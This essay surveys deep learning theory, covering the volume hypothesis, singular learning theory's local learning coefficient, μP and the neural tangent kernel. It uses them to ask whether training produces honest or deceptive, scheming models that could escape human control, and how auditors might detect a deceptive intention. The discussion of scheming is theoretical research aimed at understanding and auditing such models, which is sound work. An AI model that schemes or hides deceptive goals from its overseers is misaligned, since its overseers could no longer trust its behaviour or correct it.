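Volume settles the question only if gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this on standard networks and datasets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They estimated how often SGD reached a particular function when run until the network made no training errors, and compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two correlated well, even among the tiny fraction of functions that had high probability. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, although it causes some smaller differences. Hubinger used this work as evidence for low path dependence.

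Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the theoretical case relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, that don't directly apply to practical networks. Other researchers have avoided these assumptions by searching for weights at random instead of using gradient descent.

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalize well as long as they have a low training loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up much more of the weight space than bad ones. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trace the result to the architecture. It holds when the loss function changes, but disappears when the ordinary network is replaced by one designed to lack the usual bias toward simplicity.

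Later experiments seemed to conflict. As Pakman and colleagues recount, in 2024 Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network classified every training example correctly, and found that the resulting networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD. They could use at most 32 training examples and two classes, because the search quickly takes too much computation. Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, reported in 2026 that typical low-loss networks often generalize as well as or better than networks trained with highly optimized SGD. In one of their examples, the typical networks' advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough.

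Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used three small image classifiers with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, each restricted to $+1$ or $-1$. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which each have ten classes.

Drawing random weights until one setting fits 600 images would take far too long. Instead, a program wandered through the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. This gave an estimate of how many settings produce each combination, from which the researchers read off the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The slowest run took 645 hours. The results for the smallest network were:

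| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Guessing would score 10 percent, so the architecture and the data account for much of the accuracy without gradient descent. Across all three networks, gradient descent's lead over random weights shrank from 21–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. The lead did not shrink at every step. For the deeper network on MNIST, for example, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images.

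These results support the volume hypothesis as a partial explanation. The number of networks also drops quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy, so when gradient descent scores several points higher, it has reached networks that random search would almost never find. A tenfold advantage in volume, like the one the honest function has in the invented example, might therefore not determine which function training finds. Pakman and colleagues caution that they did not set out to model modern large-scale training.

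Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, provide a theorem that covers ordinary continuous weights. They consider a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, then with high probability the large network's error on new examples is at most about

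$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic terms. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, and together these take up far more volume than the settings that generalize badly. Doubling the width of the large network only doubles the bound, even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights. Nobody could feasibly run this learner, but it shows that good generalization doesn't always require a clever optimizer.

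The theorem also has a version for data with some wrong labels, which matters when a supervisor makes mistakes. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error is at most about $W\epsilon$ for suitable depths and sample sizes. With a width $W$ of 100 and 1 percent wrong labels, this bound is already 100 percent before any constants, so it gives no guarantee.

### What theory could settle

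None of this work compares honest with deceptive solutions. The experiments with random weights measure accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, and Madhow and Wang make a similar assumption. A deceptive model could get a perfect score on such a test. If a small honest network and a small deceptive one both fit the training data, the theorem applies equally to both.

Theory could help with several of the disputed premises. Researchers can study path dependence by repeating training with different starting weights or data order and checking whether the models agree on inputs unlike the training data. They could also build small networks that behave well in training for different reasons, then compare how much volume each kind of solution occupies in parameter space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose,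 2025) addresses part of the problem of measuring these volumes, and the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory is a related measure of how much room a solution has. A better account of inductive bias might also show whether the extra reasoning that a schemer needs outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

A theory of inductive bias cannot settle other premises. One is that scheming would help a model achieve its goals, which depends partly on the model's chances of escaping human control and on whether its goals would survive further training. Another is that developers will train models to pursue long-term goals, which is their choice.

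Current results apply least directly to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The volume calculation starts from random weights and keeps only networks that fit a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of text, so the volumes that matter are probably those of the solutions training can reach from that model. The model's own actions then change the data it learns from, and training normally stops before every reward is perfect. None of the experiments with random weights reproduces these conditions.

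Belrose and Pope offer a Bayesian interpretation of one common form of reinforcement learning, in which a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior. The starting model acts as the prior, and the rewards act as evidence about which actions to take. But a prior over actions doesn't settle which network produces them, which is what the dispute about deception is over, because two models with different goals can choose the same actions on every training prompt.

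## What academic theory can predict about training

Theorists can calculate some simple things about training and check their answers against experiments, but nobody can yet calculate whether training will produce an honest or a deceptive model. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues gathered the theorists' results to argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging. The results fall into five groups: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

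Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will give AI safety work rigorous foundations. They expect AI to need some regulation, and they point out that a technology no one can clearly describe is hard to regulate. But the theory they envision predicts aggregate quantities in the average case and gives no guarantees about the worst case. They also expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. This limits its use for alignment, where the failures that matter most are often rare or hidden.

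### Which patterns a network learns first

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without its nonlinear steps. The mango network would become one if its units no longer replaced negative results with zero. A deep linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, but its training is still complicated because the weights in successive layers multiply one another.

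The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, $u$ and $v$, so an input $x$ produces the output $uvx$. Suppose the right answer is always $sx$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s - uv)^2$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = v(s - uv), \qquad \tau \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s - uv),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The quantity $u^2 - v^2$ never changes, so two weights that start equal stay equal. Writing $a$ for the product $uv$, the rates combine into

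$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)(s - a) = 2a(s - a).$$

The factor $s - a$ is the remaining error, and the factor $a$ is what the network has learned so far. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$.

Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a full deep linear network can split into independent equations of this kind, one for each pattern in the data. A pattern pairs a combination of inputs with the combination of outputs that tends to go with it. For example, brown, soft fruit might tend to be sweet and spoil quickly. The strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. A pattern that starts at a small value $a_0$ reaches half its final size at

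$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

The table gives this time for two patterns, with a single-layer network for comparison:

| Network | Pattern of strength 4 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, starting value 0.001 | $0.69\tau$ | $0.69\tau$ |
| Two layers, starting value 0.001 | $1.04\tau$ | $3.45\tau$ |
| Two layers, starting value 0.000001 | $1.90\tau$ | $6.91\tau$ |

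A single layer learns both patterns at the same pace. Two layers learn the stronger pattern first, and when it is 99 percent complete, the weaker one has reached only 2.5 percent of its final size. Smaller starting weights widen the gap. According to Simon and colleagues, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights also strengthen this tendency. Ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones too, but the equation doesn't give the timing in those networks.

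In alignment, an important exception to a general rule might be a weak pattern because it rarely comes up. A pattern of strength 0.01 that starts at 0.001 takes about $110\tau$ to reach half its size, roughly a hundred times as long as the pattern of strength 4. If a developer stopped training early, the network would have learned the rule but barely begun to learn the exception.

The equation can't predict which of two rules a network will learn when both fit the training data, because the exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. The sample in which every good mango was both brown and soft violates that assumption. The solution also requires the starting weights to be aligned with the patterns in the data.

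### Networks of infinite width

Another way to simplify a network is to let the number of units in each layer grow without limit. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then use it for real gases.

The first limit that theorists solved for training depends on how one lesson spreads to other cases. When gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the score for mango $x'$, the score for another mango $x$ changes as well. To a first approximation, the size of the change depends on the neural tangent kernel,

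$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta),$$

which compares how the two scores respond to small changes in each weight. Suppose the network gives a good mango a score of 0.3 when it should be 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss, one step raises the score of a second mango by $0.1 \times 0.7 \times K$. That is 0.14 if the kernel between them is 2, and only 0.007 if it is 0.1.

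In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that it stays fixed in one infinite-width limit. Training then reduces to a linear problem with a known solution, and theorists can accurately predict the network's average error on new examples from the architecture and the structure of the data. Hobbhahn's first test requires this kind of forecast, but for particular learned properties in realistic networks.

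The kernel stays fixed because each weight hardly moves. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of $N$ units, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to rise by only $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 with 10,000 units. The units therefore keep responding to almost the same things as before training, which theorists call lazy training. If the sum is divided by $N$ instead, each contribution has to rise by 1 however wide the network is. The units then have to adapt to the data, which is called rich training, or feature learning.

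The same distinction appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 units learns to copy a "teacher" network of three units. The two runs differ only in a number that multiplies the network's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move. Seemingly small changes to a training setup can therefore lead to different kinds of solution.

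Most of the skills people want from neural networks depend on feature learning, which the fixed-kernel theory leaves out. As a result, the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. Theories of the rich limit, in which networks do learn features, are more realistic but harder to solve. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to some infinite network, much as a weather simulation on a fine grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. No one has proved it, and finding a benefit that only finite networks have would count against it.

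Lazy training might still be relevant to alignment, because Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model can come close to it. If so, developers could measure the kernel between a training prompt and prompts they haven't trained on, and estimate how much a trained behavior, such as refusing a certain request, would generalize to them. The estimate would apply to a small update to one model. If a long run of reinforcement learning built new features, for example for reasoning about the training process, a kernel measured at the start would not reflect them.

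### Scaling laws and the edge of stability

Theorists can also try to explain regularities that experimenters have measured. Scaling laws are the best-known example. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of model size, amount of data or computing power. If the exponent for size were 0.1, making a model ten times larger would multiply its loss by $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$, and another tenfold increase would multiply it by 0.79 again.

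No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in neural scaling laws from the data and the architecture. Proposed explanations include the geometry of the data, the way networks pack many features into few units, and power laws in the tasks themselves. An infinitely large network can fit a fixed training dataset perfectly, so studying that case doesn't help explain the exponents. A theory of scaling probably has to let model size and data grow together.

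Theorists can explain more about a regularity called the edge of stability. It concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives.) Suppose that along one direction the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $x$ is the distance from the bottom. The slope is $\lambda x$, so a step of gradient descent gives

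$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \lambda x_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_t.$$

The distance shrinks only if $1 - \eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive curvature requires

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step overshoots the bottom and lands 0.9 times as far away on the other side, so the swings die out. At a curvature of 21, each step lands 1.1 times as far away, so after 50 steps the distance has grown about 117-fold, and training ought to fail.

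In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent, using the full training set at every step. For each learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose to the threshold of $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above it while the loss continued to fall.

The straight-line calculation leaves out changes in curvature from place to place. A toy example shows how these changes can stabilize training. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}yx^2$, where $y$ is itself a weight that sets the curvature in the $x$ direction. The slope with respect to $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}x^2$, so swings in $x$ cause gradient descent to reduce $y$, and larger swings reduce it faster. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 21$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the swings grow for ten steps, then begin to shrink once $y$ has dropped to about 19.9.

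Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. In real networks, another effect keeps increasing the sharpness, and the two effects balance near $2/\eta$. Theorists have proved that this increase occurs in deep linear networks, but they can't explain it quantitatively in realistic ones. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that, for several optimizers that use the full training set at each step, a smooth path with a penalty on curvature closely matches the whole course of training on realistic networks.

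The result matters for inductive bias because it shows how a setting that developers choose for speed also steers training toward flatter solutions. Developers can't yet use it to predict a model's behavior. Simon and colleagues list the relation between curvature, features and generalization among their open problems. An honest solution and a deceptive one could also be equally sharp, and no result rules this out. The theory is also less complete for the small batches and more complicated optimizers that developers normally use.

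### Settings that transfer from small models to large ones

Developers have to choose a learning rate, a batch size and many other settings, known as hyperparameters. Trying many values on the largest models would be extremely expensive. Theorists have found rules that relate good settings in one training run to good settings in another.

One rule relates the learning rate to the batch size. With SGD, training follows nearly the same path if developers double both and take half as many steps. For optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Developers who quadruple the batch size would therefore quadruple the learning rate with SGD, but only double it with these adaptive optimizers.

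The rule for width is more important. Consider a unit that adds up $N$ inputs $h_1, \dots, h_N$, each about 1 in size, after multiplying each by its own weight. If $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the total, one step changes the weight on $h_i$ by $-\eta\delta h_i$. On the same example, the total then changes by

$$-\eta\delta \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^2 \approx -\eta\delta N.$$

The same learning rate therefore has a larger effect in a wider network. Suppose 0.004 works best at a width of 256. At a width of 8,192, the change would be 32 times larger, and training might become unstable. Dividing the learning rate by 32, to get 0.000125, restores the original effect. In general, the learning rate can be written as

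$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c},$$

with $c = -1$ in this example. Developers can then tune $\eta_0$ on the small model and keep it for the large one.

This calculation covers only one layer. In 2021, Yang and Hu asked which exponents to use for the starting weights and learning rates throughout a network. They found that, apart from choices that make training blow up or have no effect, every choice leads to a limit, as width increases, in which the features either stay frozen, as in lazy training, or continue to develop. The choice that keeps them developing is called maximal update parameterization, or μP.

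In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard settings, but stayed almost the same under μP. However, the theory only describes the limit of infinite width, and doesn't fully explain why the best settings transfer so well between models of practical widths. Later studies suggest that the few statistics that determine these settings stabilize quickly as width grows.

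A rule like μP could make safety experiments more reliable. If researchers train small and large models to see how some bad tendency changes with size, a poorly chosen learning rate could produce a difference that size didn't cause. μP reduces this risk. But it only ensures that a wide network can learn features, and doesn't affect whether those features serve an honest purpose.

### Whether different models learn the same representations

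Much of this theory concerns idealized or small networks, so its relevance depends on how much different networks have in common. Simon and colleagues note that image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Theorists have also made accurate quantitative predictions about their behavior by assuming that the generators tend to use local information and adapt to geometric structure.

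Networks can also be similar internally. Each input produces a list of activations, and researchers can check whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that the better a language model performs, the more its representations resemble those of vision models, even though the language models learned from text and the vision models from images. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared "Platonic" representation of the world. Since the networks had different architectures and data, the similarity may come from structure in the world that both text and images reflect.

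The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose two models each place six words along a line:

| Model | cat, dog | car, truck | rose, tulip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 100, 101 |
| B | 0, 1 | 100, 101 | 10, 11 |

In both models, the nearest neighbor of "cat" is "dog", of "car" is "truck", and of "rose" is "tulip". A measure based on nearest neighbors would show no difference between the two representations. A measure based on all the distances would show a large one, since model A puts animals close to vehicles and model B puts them close to flowers. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent convergence between real models depends crucially on the measure. Simon and colleagues accept that the extent of the convergence is still unknown.

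If models do share representations, a method safety researchers use to find the concept of honesty in one model might work in another, and theory developed for one network would be more likely to apply to others. But shared concepts don't imply shared goals, since an honest model and a scheming model could represent honesty in the same way and use the concept very differently.

### The charge that theory has achieved little in practice

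Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who has worked at METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the paper on the Alignment Forum soon after it appeared. In his *Quick Paper Review*, he concludes that the paper makes a stronger case that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. He writes that learning mechanics has so far mainly produced more learning mechanics, which "retrodicts" facts that experimenters already knew.

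Experiments revealed the edge of stability before theorists explained it. Simon and colleagues see nothing wrong with this order, which physics also followed in finding many of its laws. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for instance, came before Newton's explanation of them. But an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence for a theory than a successful prediction, because theorists can adjust their assumptions until they get the known result.

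Chan grants that μP is an exception, but he thinks people could have found the same scaling rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. The short calculation for a single unit above supports part of his point, since it gives the right kind of correction without advanced mathematics. However, it doesn't show which exponents keep features developing throughout a deep network, which was Yang and Hu's contribution. Chan also says that the deep learning engineers he has talked to have not found academic theory useful for large language models, but this evidence is informal, and he doesn't report how many he asked.

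Simon and colleagues anticipate the complaint that theory is far from explaining large language models. They agree that a full explanation will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of small parts of the process are useful in the meantime. Their examples are scaling laws, μP, new optimizers, and methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. These examples support their case unevenly. Scaling laws help developers a great deal, but no one has derived these curves from theory. The optimizers and μP are closer to products of theory, and they mainly make training cheaper or better.

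Data attribution is more directly relevant to safety. If a model gave a dangerous answer, a developer could use it to look for the training examples that made the answer more likely. Some attribution methods use the neural tangent kernel, which only approximates the behavior of a network that learns features, so their results would need checking, for instance by retraining without the suspect examples.

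### Auditing a model and the partnership with interpretability

More seriously for alignment, Chan argues that learning mechanics could never reveal the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit it rigorously. Ambitious versions of interpretability do aim for this. He adds that even a successful learning mechanics would fall short of the paper's title, because it would cover only some aspects of deep learning.

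Data attribution slightly weakens the criticism because it applies to particular models. It identifies influential training examples, but an auditor also needs to know what the model learned from them. If the same examples can produce either an honest or a deceptive model, listing them won't show which one the auditor has.

Simon and colleagues mostly agree about the limits. They don't expect a mathematical theory of training to describe meaning, because meaningful functions are hard to write down. No one has a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in terms of pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Their plan is for theory to support auditing through mechanistic interpretability. At present, interpretability is largely qualitative and depends on human judgment about what a part of a network does. Theory could help to clarify four assumptions behind that judgment:

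- Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.
- Researchers can locate features and circuits in particular parts of a network.
- Any one feature is active or important on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complicated computations are made up of simpler parts.

An audit's conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions. Suppose an auditor looks for a direction that represents an intention to deceive and doesn't find one. The result is reassuring only if the network would have stored the intention as a direction. With a theory that derived whether it would from the training process and the data, the auditor could judge when to trust the search. The theory might also show when the assumption fails and the auditor needs another method.

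Theory could also explain why a mechanism forms. Interpretability researchers have mostly described what finished networks contain, although some have studied how grokking happens or how induction heads develop (parts of a transformer that help it continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text). Simon and colleagues compare training to evolution, which explains anatomy that would otherwise look arbitrary. Knowing why a bad mechanism forms might help developers prevent it, or at least know when in training to look for it.

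So far, most of the clearest benefits have gone from interpretability to theory. As with the Fourier features, interpretability researchers discovered induction heads and regular geometric arrangements of related concepts, and theorists then built mathematical models to explain them. These discoveries gave theorists realistic problems to work on, whereas earlier theory had often assumed very simple data. The support that theory is meant to give auditors is still mostly a plan. Theorists and interpretability researchers haven't even agreed on a formal definition of a feature.

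Useful support also does not have to come from sophisticated theory. Chan cites toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Their mathematics is much simpler than that behind μP, yet they led to variants of sparse autoencoders, tools that separate overlapping features. Chan reports that at least one leading AI company uses these in production, and he thinks this work has arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

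### Whether the missing theory is about data

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* found the current theory of learning fairly impressive. The commenter took the fact that it explains little about leading language models as a sign that the important complexity is in the data.

The commenter drew an analogy with the brain, where understanding neurons is necessary but much of what is interesting lies in how they are organized. A good theory of single neurons helps by showing how much their organization must explain. Similarly, a good theory of learning could show how much of a language model's behavior must come from its data. In physics, almost any collection of particles can behave like a gas, but the point at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on details of the particular sample. Theorists need to find out which properties of neural networks are similarly general and which depend on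 the details of a particular network.

Current theories of data are limited. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but one commenter noted that there is no clear, principled way to work this out from the tasks' loss functions alone. A theory that could do so might help predict how fine-tuning on one task changes behavior on another.

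Chan had three replies. First, theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and the experiments with random labels had shown that an explanation of generalization must refer to what the network is learning. Another decade of unsuccessful theory therefore adds little to the case for studying data. Second, simpler mathematics could have produced the insights that the commenter valued. Third, if theories of learning haven't been useful in practice, it isn't clear why a theory of data would be.

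The commenter had also used the theorem about averages over all possible targets to argue that successful generalization must reflect structure shared by the training data and the new task. Chan answered that it must equally reflect the learner's inductive bias, since a rock can't generalize no matter how much data it gets. The seven-bit experiments, which varied the bias and kept the data the same, support him. Simon and colleagues take the same position and want theories of both the data and the learner.

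Alignment also needs both a theory of the data and a theory of the learner. A theory of the data could show that the two rules the coding model might learn give different results only on programs the supervisor can't check. Developers would then know what kind of data to look for. They would still need a theory of the learner to predict which rule the model will learn when no such data are available.

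### How ambitious the theory should be

In the comments on a related post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan wrote that people should invest much more in theoretical research. He complained that academics had responded to the failure of classical theory by lowering their ambitions too far.

A commenter who works on mean field theory, a family of methods for studying rich training in very wide networks, defended partial theories with a thought experiment. Suppose people before the Second World War had worried that the sun would destroy the earth. None of their tools fully explained the sun, but abandoning them would have been a mistake, because physicists later used them to build a much fuller theory. A theory may explain only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of its parts are in place.

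Chan thought the physicists who studied the sun were in a much better position than deep learning theorists are. They knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, and they had relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. Deep learning theory has comparable scaling laws, and perhaps infinite-width limits as rough models of extreme cases. But he thinks it has only a very rudimentary account of how gradient descent produces capable systems. He wants any theory that claims to explain large parts of deep learning to offer either a clear new insight or interesting experimental results.

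The commenter thought mean field theory did contain such an insight. The neural tangent kernel expands around a trivial starting theory, while mean field theory starts from richer ones that behave better. The commenter reported that mean field theory, unlike the neural tangent kernel, reproduces the algorithm by which networks learn to generalize in modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). If so, theory can predict what algorithm a network learns, at least for a small arithmetic task. Part of the commenter's broader case rested on unpublished work.

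After talking with the commenter and reading more of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite, Chan became slightly more positive about deep learning theory, especially the mean field work. He had already named singular learning theory as an approach with the kind of new insight he wanted. Its supporters argue that classical theory used the wrong notion of generalization and ignored the many directions in which a network's weights can change without affecting the loss.

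## Singular learning theory and its use in alignment research

Singular learning theory is the main case of alignment researchers developing deep learning theory themselves. They built on mathematics that Sumio Watanabe had worked on for about two decades as a branch of Bayesian statistics. The podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024) describes the theory as broad enough to include deep neural networks. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland of the AI safety organization Timaeus want to turn it into tools for alignment. They hope to use the shape of the loss around a network's weights to work out what the network has learned, and eventually to choose training data that produce the structure they want.

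### Why counting weights misleads

Many theorems of ordinary statistics assume that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different function. Near the best setting, the loss then curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. As data accumulate, the plausible settings shrink to a small bell-shaped cloud at the bottom of the bowl. A model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples pays a complexity penalty of

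$$\frac{d}{2}\log n,$$

where log is the natural logarithm.

Neural networks violate the assumption. In the mango network, doubling the two weights and the constant that feed into one of the three intermediate units, while halving the unit's outgoing weight, leaves every score the same. The best settings therefore form the floor of a valley, and the bell-shaped approximation fails because the weights can move any distance along the floor without fitting the data worse.

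Each of the three units allows one such trade, so the data can determine at most 10 of the network's 13 numbers. Now suppose one unit is dead, meaning its total is always well below zero, so its output is always zero. Its four numbers can all change a little without any effect, and the other two units still allow one trade each, which leaves at most 7 constrained numbers. With 100 mangoes, the ordinary penalty is $6.5 \log 100 \approx 29.9$ for every solution. Counting only the constrained numbers gives 23.0 for a solution that uses all three units and 16.1 for one with a dead unit.

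*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) also uses a dead unit to show that the structure a network learns is reflected in the shape of its loss. All solutions of the mango network have 13 weights, so counting weights can't show that some solutions are simpler than others.

### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces $d/2$ with a number that depends on the solution. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum, and call their volume $V(\epsilon)$. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

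$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Each halving of $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so a learner needs about $\lambda$ more bits of information to find the smaller region inside the larger one.

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The width of this interval is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is $1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the coefficient is $1/4$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The flatter loss has the wider interval, which also shrinks by a smaller proportion as $\epsilon$ decreases.

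A completely flat direction adds nothing to the coefficient. When directions don't interact, their coefficients add, so a bowl with $d$ curved directions has a coefficient of $d/2$, as in ordinary statistics. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two interacting weights, where the loss is $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the coefficient is $1/2$ instead of 1.

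### Free energy and the trade between fit and simplicity

The coefficient matters because it helps to determine which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. For a region of weight space around a solution, the free energy is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L$ is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient at that setting. The free energy $F$ is minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior weight, before dividing by the total for all regions, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$.

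The first term favors a good fit and the second favors simplicity. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 50, while the simpler solution B has a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 20.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,430 | B |
| 182,000 | 2,426 | 2,426 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 | A |

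The two free energies are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{50 - 20}{0.012 - 0.010} = 15{,}000,$$

which gives $n \approx 182{,}000$. The change is abrupt. About 2,500 examples before the crossover, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of B, and about 2,500 examples after it, they are 100 to 1 in favor of A. Theorists call this a phase transition. The omitted terms can move it. If they differed by 10 between the two solutions, the crossover would come about 5,000 examples earlier or later.

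*You Are What You Eat* uses this result to support its warning that training could settle on a simplified version of what people want. Suppose an exception to a rule comes up in one training example in a million, and ignoring it adds 0.69 to the loss each time. In a billion examples, the exception would appear about 1,000 times, but ignoring it would raise the average loss by only 0.00000069. The learner would therefore favor a model that ignores the exception if doing so lowered the coefficient by more than about 33. The paper adds that developers who compress a finished model to run on a phone or a robot also tend to give up some accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

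In the case of deceptive alignment, an honest model and a deceptive one that behave identically in training have the same $L$, so the first terms of the formula cancel. Apart from the omitted terms, the odds between them are $n$ raised to the difference in their coefficients. With a million examples, a coefficient that is lower by 1 makes a model a million times more probable. More data of the same kind would increase these odds. But nobody has measured which of the two kinds of model has the lower coefficient.

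The coefficient $\lambda$ also predicts ordinary generalization. Under the theory's conditions, a Bayesian learner trained on $n$ examples has an expected error on new examples from the same source that exceeds the best achievable by about $\lambda/n$. With a coefficient of 50 and 100,000 training examples, the excess is 0.0005. Hoogland says that in this sense the theory "solves" generalization for Bayesian learners when the source of the data stays the same.

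### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. In a method published in 2025, Lau and colleagues instead explore the neighborhood of a trained solution $w^*$. A program repeatedly moves the weights a little way down the slope of the loss, adds random noise, and pulls them back toward $w^*$. It records the loss as it goes. The estimate is

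$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss of the samples} - L(w^*)\right),$$

where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If $n\beta$ is 10,000 and the samples have an average loss of 2.005 around a solution with a loss of 2.000, the estimate is 50.

The method works because random noise raises the loss more when the loss increases in more directions. At a high enough $n\beta$, each direction in which the loss rises as $w^2$ contributes $1/2$ to the estimate, and each in which it rises as $w^4$ contributes $1/4$. These values match those from the volume calculation.

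The sampler has to stay close enough to the solution to measure the region around it, but move far enough to detect the shape of the loss. Doing both has proved difficult in large models.

### Watching structure form during training

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Hoogland compares it with embryology. In a zebrafish embryo, cells repeatedly divide into more specialized lineages. Ten two-way branches in a row can produce 1,024 outcomes, so a biologist who understands the branching points doesn't have to explain every final cell type separately. If a network's training also has a limited number of important transitions, studying them might be easier than reverse engineering the finished network.

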